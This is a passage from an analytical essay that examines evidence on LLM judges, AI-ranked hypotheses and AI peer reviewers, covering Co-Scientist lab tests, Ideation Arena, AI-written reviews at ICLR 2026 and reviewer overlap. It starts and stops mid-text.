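| Cancer specialists rate drug proposals | 78 proposals, 9 specialists | Mostly favourable | No, an oncologist had screened them |
| Leukaemia drugs, some with earlier evidence | 5 drugs | 3 reduced cell viability | No, experts chose them from the top 30 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | 3 drugs | 1 reduced cell viability | No, experts chose them |
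| Leukaemia drug combinations | 7 combinations, 2 cell lines | 5 synergistic in one line, 3 in the other | No, there were no low-ranked combinations for comparison |
| Liver fibrosis targets | 3 targets | Drugs for 2 reduced fibrosis in lab-grown tissue | No, experts chose them |
| How certain genetic elements spread between bacteria | 1 question | Top-ranked hypothesis matched an unpublished finding | Yes, but only once |

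### What the laboratory results add

The laboratory tests show that Co-Scientist, working with experts, can find hypotheses worth testing, but they don't show how much the ranking contributed and how much the experts did. If three of five drugs work, that may be because the tournament ranks well, because most of the system's suggestions are good, or because oncologists know which drugs to pick. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing low-ranked hypotheses too.

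The bacterial result is the exception. The researchers posed a question they had already answered but not published, and the top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. This is impressive, but one success can't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

The one new leukaemia drug that worked was KIRA6, which the system had proposed specifically for a leukaemia cell line called MOLM-13. The proposal predicted that the drug would inhibit the growth of such cells more than that of healthy ones. In the laboratory, it took 1,750 nanomolar of KIRA6 to halve the growth of MOLM-13 cells but only 180 nanomolar for the non-leukaemia control cells, the opposite of the prediction. The drug did work well on another leukaemia line, KG-1a, at 10 nanomolar, which Gottweis and colleagues present as a promising result. It may well be, but the detailed argument that the judges had assessed was wrong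 about the cells it focused on.

Gottweis and colleagues describe the cell tests as an early check that can't replace animal studies or clinical trials. They also warn that the system relies on open-access papers, may repeat irreproducible findings, and has little access to negative results. The missing negative results are a likely source of shared error. If three laboratories have tried an idea and failed without publishing, every agent in the system will rate the idea equally promising.

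### How often LLM judges agree with experts

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between LLMs and experts on a much larger scale. They gave 24 AI systems the titles and abstracts of works cited by real computer-science papers, and each system proposed a research idea. In more than 6,000 comparisons, 105 researchers chose between two proposals without knowing which systems had written them. The team then asked 14 LLM judges to make the same comparisons.

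The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with the experts on overall quality 72.6% of the time, counting ties as half. The other 13 judges scored between 59.5% and 68.8%, and guessing would score about 51%. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where the best judge reached 64.6% and only three exceeded 60%. This weakness is worrying because an infeasible idea can look excellent until someone tries it.

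Chen and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can't yet reliably reproduce expert preferences. This counts less against the judges if experts often disagree with each other, but the figures on expert agreement are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues report that pairs of experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, but also a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). For a choice that splits evenly between two options, that alpha would normally mean about 80% agreement.

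The difference matters because disagreement among experts limits how often any judge can match them. If two experts agree only 56.8% of the time, even a judge that always picked the more popular proposal would match an individual expert at most about 68% of the time, and the best LLM judge would already be at that limit. If experts agree 80% of the time, the limit is nearly 90%, and the best LLM judge is well below it.

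Chen and colleagues also ran 11 of the judges on 500 comparisons in both orders. GPT-4o made the same choice both times in only 45.0% of comparisons, while the others did so in 71% to 93%. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-Max, agreed with experts less often than Kimi K2, whose choices changed with the order about twice as often.

The 60% bias in the earlier example is also realistic. When two systems were about equally strong, LLM judges picked the longer proposal as better overall in 58.9% of decided comparisons, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 62 points. Some of that lead may be deserved, since longer proposals can contain useful detail. Experts also favored the longer proposal, but less often, at 55.8% of the time.

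The study also casts doubt on whether rounds of AI criticism reliably improve ideas. Of five agent designs built on the model DeepSeek V3.2, experts rated only one above the plain model. ResearchAgent, in which AI validators repeatedly score a proposal, used eight times as much text per query as the plain model and finished 17th, ten places below it. Chen and colleagues had switched off the agents' search tools to give every system the same information, which may have hurt some designs badly. Even so, the result supports seeking outside confirmation when a system's own ratings keep rising.

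*Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shows how such ratings can make AI hypotheses look better than they are. Its system revised hypotheses on questions drawn from the 100 highest-scoring papers at ICLR 2025, and an LLM judge compared the results with the real papers' abstracts. After 12 rounds, the AI hypotheses averaged 17.8 Elo points above the abstracts, equivalent to winning about 53% of matches. A mild bias could explain that entire lead. The comparison also favors the AI hypotheses because a hypothesis can predict any result, while an abstract has to report what happened.

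### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Even perfect agreement with experts would not show whether an idea works. To test that, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas from their 2024 study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* In the earlier study, 79 reviewers rated ideas from 49 researchers, some of whom were also reviewers, alongside ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel. The study also found limitations in LLMs as automatic judges of ideas.

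The agent had chosen its ideas in a similar way to Co-Scientist. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs competitors with similar records.

For the follow-up, 43 researchers each received a random idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

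| | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but there were so few projects that this difference could be due to chance.

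Experts' scores before execution barely predicted the scores after it. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for them could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a modest positive relationship is still possible.

Si and colleagues looked for the reasons in the reviewers' comments. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but thought successful experiments would make a solid paper. Once the results were available, reviewers noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. In six AI projects, the people running the experiments replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones, but leaving those projects out did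 not change the conclusions.

The study used human ratings, so it does not directly test LLM tournaments. It also did not compare ideas that the agent's tournament had ranked high with ones it had ranked low. The projects were small studies of prompting techniques, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. But a tournament judge faces the same difficulty as the human reviewers. Two proposals can each depend on their method working, and the judge has to guess which method will fail.

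### What a high rank is worth before the experiment

A high rank means the judge repeatedly preferred a hypothesis to others in the same pool. Given the GPQA results, rank is a reasonable guide to what a scientist should read first, which is useful when the system produces more hypotheses than anyone can read. The experts in the leukaemia study needed only about three hours for their final review.

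A hypothesis's rating measures how it compares with the others in its pool, not how likely it is to be true. The winner of a bad pool can therefore be rated as high as the winner of a good one. A large, stable lead is no better evidence than a small or unstable one if the judge favours something other than merit, or if all the agents are missing the same negative result.

The most useful next test would be to run experiments on both high-ranked and low-ranked hypotheses without telling the experimenters the rankings. If the true success rates were 60% for the top group and 30% for the bottom group, about 40 hypotheses from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Experts should not help select the hypotheses, because the test would then again measure their judgment as well as the tournament's ranking.

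## Three AI reviewers and 45 scientists on 82 journal papers

Kim and colleagues tested the individual criticisms in reviews instead of comparing verdicts. They asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own human reviewers, and others came from AI reviewers built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists spent 469 hours on the work.

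The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences and appeared in Nature or its sister journals, mostly Nature Communications. The AI reviewers read the version the authors had posted before review. Each could open the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. All three received the same prompt, which asked for at most five criticisms in order of importance.

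### Rating one criticism at a time

The scientists, who knew the paper's subfield, first judged whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated the criticism significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not worth including. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues call a criticism fully positive if it is correct, has the highest significance rating and comes with enough evidence.

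Experts gave GPT-5.2's criticisms 442 ratings, counting both ratings where two experts read the same paper. In 384 of these, they judged the criticism correct. They also judged it significant in 260 of the 384, and well supported in all but one of the 260. Experts also found few of the human reviewers' significant criticisms poorly supported, so the composite mostly measures correctness and significance.

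The experts also agreed least on significance. On 27 papers, a second expert rated the same criticisms, and the two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9%. Because most criticisms are correct, two experts would often agree on correctness by chance, and kappa, which adjusts for this, is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and comes to 0.82.

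### How single reviewers compared

For each paper, the expert also picked the best and worst of the human reviewers. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
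| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a higher composite score than the best human reviewer (p = 0.009). The other two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer's. All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer did, but their correct criticisms were more often significant.

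The five-item limit probably helped the AI reviewers, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them. A reviewer who can list only five points leaves out the comments on typos and the afterthoughts that lower a human reviewer's percentage. The best human reviewers made about 5 fully positive criticisms per expert reading and GPT-5.2 made about 2.4, so an author would have got more useful advice from the human, but also more comments to skip.

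A later test weakens this objection, at least for the newer GPT-5.4. When Kim and colleagues raised the model's limit from five criticisms per paper to 15, its average rose from 3.60 to 7.35. An AI judge applying the experts' criteria rated 95.5% of the criticisms fully positive under the higher limit, compared with 93.8% under the lower one.

The human reviews contained no match for 26.0% of the AI criticisms. Experts rated 81.8% of these unmatched criticisms correct and 48.1% fully positive. Some came from work that people rarely do, such as checking a paper's equations against its code. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had done this and said it takes too much time to do regularly.

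### Recurring weaknesses

Kim and colleagues also sorted 260 of the experts' comments about AI weaknesses into 16 kinds. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. In one case, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that CERN collaborations normally keep internal. In another, Claude called an ecology paper's models weakly predictive because their main variables explained at most 36% of the variation. The expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!"

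In another 46 comments, experts said the AI reviewers' demands were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope, such as a request that a brain-imaging study include patient data that nobody has collected. In 37 comments, experts pointed out that the AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude wrote that an air-quality study had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction and gives an equation for it. The next most common complaints were repetition among the three AI reviewers (28) and vague or long-winded reviews (24).

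A panel would probably help more with oversights, since one reviewer may find an equation that another missed. A pipeline could also check every claim of a missing item against the paper. Ignorance of a field's norms is harder to fix by adding reviewers. Experts found this problem in both GPT-5.2 and Claude, and a norm that researchers rarely write down is likely to be missing from every model's training data.

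### How much the reviewers overlapped

Kim and colleagues measured overlap by splitting each criticism into its target, the complaint about that target, and the evidence. If one reviewer wants error bars on Figure 2 and another dislikes its colours, their criticisms have the same target but different complaints. Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar if the target and the complaint were the same, even if the evidence differed.

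The reviews produced about 65,000 pairs, too many to compare by hand, so GPT-5.4 labelled them. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 different ones (3.2%). If these error rates hold for all pairs, then

measured rate = 0.871 × true rate + 0.032 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the corrected overlap. Kim and colleagues' headline figures are 21.0% for two different AI reviewers and 3.1% for two different humans. In their detailed results, these figures are 20.9% and 3.4%, and the overlap between an AI reviewer and a human is 5.1%.

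The human figure depends heavily on the correction, since GPT-5.4 originally matched 6.0% of human pairs. The corrected figure would be about 5.7% if GPT-5.4 had wrongly matched one of the 94 test pairs instead of three, and about 0.8% if it had wrongly matched five. The test pairs also included no human–human pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 7.7% for humans and from 16.2% to 25.4% for AI reviewers. The AI reviewers clearly overlapped more than the humans did, but the data don't establish that they overlapped six or seven times as much.

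In one example of repetition, GPT-5.2 and Claude both doubted the same claim in a paper on NequIP, a machine-learning model of the forces between atoms. The paper claimed that NequIP needed up to a thousand times less training data than its rivals, including the model DeepMD. GPT-5.2 objected that the test data might contain near-copies of the training data, because successive frames of a simulation look alike. Claude objected that the paper compared NequIP trained on 133 structures with DeepMD trained on 133,500, instead of showing how each model improved with more data. The authors would need different experiments to answer the two objections. Counting them as repetition is reasonable if the question is whether the claim is well supported, but a meta-review that merged them into one would lose information.

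### Did the five-item limit raise the overlap?

AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews 8.8. This difference in length almost certainly explains part of the gap in measured agreement between AI and human reviewers, because the measure is the share of possible pairs of criticisms that match. That share falls as reviews get longer, even when the reviewers agree just as much. If two reviewers each make the same five criticisms, they agree completely, but only 5 of the 25 possible pairs match, or 20%. With ten identical criticisms each, only 10 of 100 pairs match, or 10%.

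Multiplying the overlap rate by the number of criticisms in the other review roughly removes this effect. An AI criticism then has about 0.9 matches in another AI's review (4.2 × 20.9%), and a human criticism has about 0.3 in another human's (8.8 × 3.4%). That is a threefold difference, compared with about sixfold for the pair rates.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the instructions. The prompt told all three models to put the most significant problems first and listed six criteria in order of priority. Human reviewers asked for their five most serious objections would probably overlap more too. This makes the comparison with human reviewers less clean, but the study may resemble a real pipeline quite well, since one can easily give every reviewer the same prompt. Separating the models' effect from the prompt's would require varying the instructions or giving human reviewers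 the same limit.

### Redundancy or shared error?

The 21% figure counts matching criticisms whether or not they are correct, so it doesn't measure how often the AI reviewers were wrong together. Two reviewers share an error when they make the same wrong criticism or miss the same real flaw. If they make the same valid criticism, they are redundant but not wrong.

Experts marked about 15% of the AI criticisms as incorrect. If shared criticisms were wrong as often as the rest, about one in seven of them would be a shared error. The real proportion could be much lower if most mistakes are careless misreadings that differ from model to model, or higher if most come from ignorance of the same norms. To find out, we would need to know how often the incorrect criticisms overlap.

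Experts rated AI criticisms correct 84.4% of the time when a human reviewer had made the same criticism and 81.8% of the time when none had, a difference that could be due to chance. One would expect a larger gap if agreement with a human made a criticism more reliable. The gap may be small because some human reviewers made the same mistakes as the AI reviewers. The experts also had to mark a criticism incorrect if any part of its main point was wrong or unclear, so an AI reviewer could fail on a detail even when the shared objection was sound. Mistakes by GPT-5.4 in matching criticisms would also make the difference look smaller.

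The study provides better evidence about flaws that all three models missed. On average, one AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms. If the three models' misses were independent, together they would have raised about 74% (1 − 0.637³). They raised 59.2%, about what two reviewers with independent misses would raise (1 − 0.637² = 59.4%). The same holds for all human criticisms, valid or not, of which one model raised 26.9% on average and three together raised 46.3%.

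About 41% of the human criticisms that experts considered correct, significant and well supported therefore appeared in none of the three models' reviews. This is an upper bound on the models' shared blind spots, because a model may have noticed a problem but had no room to include it. In the test of GPT-5.4, raising the limit from five criticisms to 15 increased the share of these human criticisms it made from 26.6% to 42.3%, so under the lower limit it left out much of what it could find. Some human criticisms are also unusual enough that few reviewers of any kind would make them. On average, one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of another's points.

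The AI reviewers often criticised the same part of a paper as the scientists but raised a different problem. Together, they covered the part of the paper addressed by 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same complaint in only 46.3% of cases. A pipeline that checks only whether its reviewers examined the statistics section, for example, would overestimate how many of that section's problems they found.

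### The strongest case for AI reviews

Newer models have done better still in comparisons of whole reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to give academics feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. These human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 judged which review was better.

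The AI judge preferred the AI review in 100% of pairs, and former journal editors did so in 87%, Times Higher Education reports. The editor sample included only three editors and ten randomly chosen pairs. If each editor judged all ten, 87% means 26 of 30 judgments. Even if those judgments were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%, which would still be a clear preference for the AI reviews.

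King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and that incorrect claims were about a third as common in them as in the human reviews. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, the AI reviewers were less accurate than the best human. The newer model may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different papers and different ways of checking claims.

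Musgrave, a political scientist, argues in his newsletter that the study claims too much from a limited sample. He also objects that the judges did not see the manuscripts, so they could favor a review for its form without knowing whether its criticisms were right. He adds that the judges scored reviews against a rubric, whereas a good human reviewer may focus on the few points that decide whether a paper works. All three objections are serious, especially the second, because a confident but mistaken criticism can look excellent to someone who has not read the paper.

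Musgrave also says that the study had no test to separate form from substance. King and Worthington did take steps toward one by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, to test whether the judge simply preferred AI prose, and by checking the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Musgrave's own experience also supports AI reviewing. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the paper and found that its critique confirmed and extended his own.

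The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, for less than $1 per paper. The AI gave no score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. But participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

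Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% said the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, roughly one for every 40 papers. The reviews were also labeled as AI, and respondents could have rated them higher or lower for that reason alone. Still, the results fit those of Kim and colleagues, and the three studies together suggest that a good AI review has some value.

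### What a second and third AI reviewer add

King and Worthington compared one AI review at a time with human reviews, as did the AAAI organisers, so neither comparison shows what another AI review would add. Two reviewers who each find 60% of a paper's flaws will together find 84% if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they find the same flaws. Testing each reviewer separately would show 60% in either case.

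Kim and colleagues addressed this by assembling different panels from the reviews of 53 papers. The table shows the average number of criticisms per paper.

| Panel | All criticisms | Raised by only one member | Fully positive and raised by only one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 human, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

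Replacing one human with an AI reviewer did not lower the last measure, but replacing all three cut it by more than half. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overlap among the AI reviewers. The five-item limit also matters, because the all-AI panel made half as many criticisms as the all-human panel. The share of criticisms that were both fully positive and unique was almost the same, at 14.2% for three AIs and 15.1% for three humans. The AI reviewers repeated each other more, but a larger share of their criticisms was useful.

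The last column also leaves out serious flaws that two or three reviewers found. The all-AI panel made 7.5 fully positive criticisms per paper, or 2.5 per reviewer. If each of the 5.7 shared criticisms was made by two or three reviewers, the panel found roughly 3.7 to 4.7 different useful points. The second and third AI reviewers together therefore added between one and two useful points to the first reviewer's 2.5. The extra reviewers help and cost little to run, but three of them find far fewer than three times as many useful points as one.

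A pipeline can lose some of this gain when it filters the reviewers' criticisms. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 act as a meta-reviewer and remove criticisms that it did not rate as fully positive. For the all-AI panel, this removed about a third of the useful criticisms that only one reviewer had made (1.8 fell to 1.2), but less than a fifth of those that several had made (5.7 fell to 4.7). The numbers are small, but the filter seems more likely to remove useful criticisms that only one reviewer makes, which are the main reason to have more than one reviewer.

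## AI-written reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) applies an automatic measure of text similarity to all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Experts can match criticisms one by one in a few hundred reviews, but not in tens of thousands. A detector had labelled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as written entirely by AI. The team also ran two AI reviewers on 60 of the papers.

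Baumann and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers agree with each other too much, which they call a hivemind effect, and that current AI systems should not write paper reviews. They argue that human reviewers' biases partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data probably share theirs. However, they measured the similarity of the reviews' text and scores, which is weaker evidence of shared error because reviewers can also agree because they are right.

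### Which reviews were AI-written

The labels come from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement. Baumann and colleagues compared the fully AI-generated reviews with all the others, so AI had helped with more than a third of the reviews in their comparison group. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than fully human-written and fully AI-generated reviews would.

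Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) independently tested Pangram's detector in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. It caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and flagged no purely human ones. But it also labelled as AI 3.1% of the human reviews that a language model had only polished, and they warn that the 21% figure may be too high. Correcting for this error would lower the figure only to about 19%, even if people had written all the other reviews and had a model polish every one.

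Reviews in which a person supplied the main points and a model expanded them are a bigger problem. The detector can identify AI-written text, but not whether AI judged the paper. A reviewer might read the paper, choose a score and leave only the writing to a chatbot. Emi argues that many reviewers left the judgment to AI as well, citing the higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement. That is plausible, but reviewers who use AI heavily may also be more lenient themselves.

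Baumann and colleagues checked the labels against 58 complaints from authors who believed that AI had written a particular review. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. This gives the labels some support, but Pangram had put its results online, so some authors may have looked up their reviews before complaining.

### Turning reviews into similarity figures

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects in similar language get vectors that point in similar directions. For two reviews with vectors a and b,

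cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (1, 2) and (2, 1), it is 4/5, or 0.8.

Baumann and colleagues used this to compare reviews both within and across papers. IntraSim averages the similarity of every pair of reviews of the same paper, so a paper with four reviews contributes six pairs. InterSim compares reviews of different papers by the same kind of reviewer, such as GPT-5.1's reviews of two papers, and shows how generic the reviews are. IntraSim is more relevant to reviewer panels because it comes closer to measuring how much a second review adds.

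In the simulation, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reviewed the 60 papers using the same instructions, adapted from those of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI authors and reviewers. A within-paper AI pair is therefore one GPT review and one Claude review. In the table, d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | AI reviews | Comparison group | d |
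|---|---|---|---|
| Same paper, simulation | 0.882 | 0.811 | 1.47 |
| Same paper, simulation, weaknesses and questions only | 0.835 | 0.658 | 1.93 |
| Different papers, simulation, GPT-5.1 | 0.646 | 0.470 | 3.55 |
| Different papers, simulation, Claude | 0.553 | 0.470 | 1.41 |
| Different papers, real reviews | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.29 |
| Different papers, real reviews, weaknesses and questions only | 0.495 | 0.471 | 0.35 |
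| Different papers, real reviews of similar length | 0.480 | 0.471 | 0.14 |

The effect is large in the simulation and small in the real reviews. If similarities follow bell curves, the simulation's d of 1.47 means that a random AI pair is more similar than a random human pair about 85% of the time. For the real reviews, the figure is about 58%, and it falls to 54% when the reviews are of similar length. The difference is statistically significant in all 21 ICLR subject areas, including causal reasoning, where d was only 0.02. But 15,899 reviews form about 126 million pairs, and with that many pairs even a negligible difference can be significant.

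The figures for real reviews also compare only reviews of different papers, so they don't show whether two AI reviews of the same paper agree too much. The data could help answer this, since 1,850 papers had at least two reviews of each kind.

Much of the gap between simulation and reality probably comes from the simulation's use of the same instructions for every review. In the simulation, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In a sample of real AI-written reviews, no phrase appeared in more than 0.8%. Reviewers at ICLR presumably used various models and prompts, and some probably edited the result. The effect persists despite this variety, as Baumann and colleagues point out, but little of it remains. An automated research pipeline that gives every reviewer the same prompt is more like the simulation.

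### Style and substance

Embeddings reflect both the content of a review and its wording. "The experiments convincingly support the main claim" and "The experiments do not support the main claim" are opposite judgments, but they share a subject and most of their words, so an embedding model may place them close together. Two people can also describe the same flaw so differently that their reviews look unrelated. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly capture differences in viewpoint or argument.

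AI reviews of different papers are more alike than human reviews of different papers, so some of the similarity between AI reviews of the same paper has nothing to do with that paper. The similarity between human reviews is 0.470 for different papers and 0.811 for the same paper, a gain of 0.341. Calculating this gain for AI reviews would require comparing a GPT review of one paper with a Claude review of another, which Baumann and colleagues do not report. If that similarity were about 0.54, slightly below the similarity between Claude's own reviews of different papers, the gain would be the same as for humans. A common style and format could then explain the whole difference between AI reviews (0.882) and human reviews (0.811) of the same paper.

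Comparing only the weaknesses and questions gives better evidence, because independent reviewers have the most room to differ there, whereas any two competent summaries of a paper should be similar. With summaries and strengths removed, similarity fell from 0.811 to 0.658 among human reviews, but only from 0.882 to 0.835 among AI reviews. A common style explains this less easily, because the gap between AI and human similarity grew much more for reviews of the same paper than for reviews of different papers. The comparison still doesn't show whether the shared criticisms were right. Kim and colleagues matched individual criticisms, which tests agreement on substance more closely, and also found more overlap among AI reviewers than among people.

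Having a language model rewrite the human reviews in its own style, without changing their points, would directly measure the effect of style. If their similarity then rose to that of the AI reviews, style would explain most of the AI reviews' excess similarity.

### What the scores have in common

Comparing scores avoids the effect of the reviews' writing style, though the papers' style may still affect the scores. GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores for the 60 papers had a correlation of 0.49, while the correlation between an AI score and a human score was 0.15. Scores from two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference, so a single AI reviewer matched a human about as well as another human did.

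Even the 0.15 correlation is a little low, because it pools two models whose average scores differ, 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude. Measured separately, the correlation with human scores was 0.26 for GPT and 0.12 for Claude. The human figures also seem to include the AI-written reviews. The conference-wide correlation uses 112,180 pairs, about as many as all 75,800 reviews would produce, and removing the AI-labelled reviews would leave only about 70,000 pairs.

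The high correlation between the two models still needs an explanation. Suppose human reviewers agree only because they respond to the same quality in a paper, each with some unrelated error, and the two models respond to it as well. That quality alone would give the models a correlation of

(0.26 × 0.12) / 0.14 ≈ 0.22

The actual correlation between the models was 0.49, so more than half of their agreement would come from something on which human reviewers do not agree. This could be a shared mistake, a shared taste for a certain kind of paper, or a real strength or flaw that people notice only inconsistently. With 60 papers, the estimate is very rough. Claude's correlation with human scores was not significantly different from zero, and the plausible range for the correlation between the models is about 0.27 to 0.66.

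These figures depend heavily on the model. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, tested three models on the versions of 50 ICLR 2026 papers that the human reviewers had read. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.62. The correlations for two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, were −0.01 and 0.13, neither distinguishable from zero. GPT-5's correlation would be roughly 0.4 if its scores were compared with a single human's instead of an average of about four. That is still higher than GPT-5.1's 0.26 in the other sample, though both samples are small.

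GPT-5 also gave higher scores than the human reviewers, averaging 6.8 against their 4.3, and the two open models averaged 7.9. The gap between accepted and rejected papers was 1.53 points in the human scores and 0.87 in GPT-5's, while the open models scored both groups almost the same.

Agreement between models varies just as widely. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the rank correlations between different models' ratings of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Average ratings ranged from 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 8.43 for Jev. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two models judge independently, because a model that gives nearly every paper the same rating leaves little variation to correlate with another model's ratings.

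Baumann and colleagues also found that AI scores rose after a language model rewrote the papers without adding new science, so a high score may partly reflect presentation.

### Predicting which papers got in

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well each kind of score predicted ICLR's decisions. They used AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. If two accepted papers scored 7 and 5 and two rejected papers scored 6 and 3, the accepted paper would have the higher score in three of the four pairs, giving an AUC of 0.75.

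On the 8,015 papers with at least one human-written and one AI-written review, the AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores. Part of this gap arises because ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so a paper with one AI-written review typically had three human scores to average. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were 0.798 and 0.751, a gap less than half as large but still statistically significant.

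The rest of the gap is hard to interpret because area chairs read the reviews before making their recommendations, so human scores predict decisions partly by influencing them. The organisers also gave area chairs a reason to discount AI-written reviews. ICLR (2025) announced during the review period that it would use detection tools to help area chairs find poor or AI-generated reviews. It later explained that it had run two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs about those that both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. An area chair who gave such a review less weight would have lowered the AUC of AI scores, however good the review was.

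After a user exploited a flaw in the OpenReview website and released reviewers' identities, the organisers reset all scores to their values before the authors' replies and assigned new area chairs. These chairs had to infer how the interrupted discussions would have ended, so they may have relied more on the original scores in their decisions.

Combining human and AI scores gave an AUC of 0.884 on the 8,015 papers and 0.879 on the 1,850, higher than human or AI scores alone. The AI scores may contain useful information that the human scores lack, or area chairs, who also saw the AI-written reviews, may have given those scores some weight. In the second case, adding the AI scores would improve the prediction even if they were useless as judgments of the science.

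Baumann and colleagues present the lower AUC of AI scores as a practical harm of monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same few models, but the figures don't establish this because a lower AUC could simply mean that each AI-written review is less useful on its own. It would be evidence of monoculture if a second AI review of a paper added less than a second human review. Testing this requires comparing one and two reviews of each kind on the same papers, and the published subsets contain different papers.

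### Three providers on the same papers

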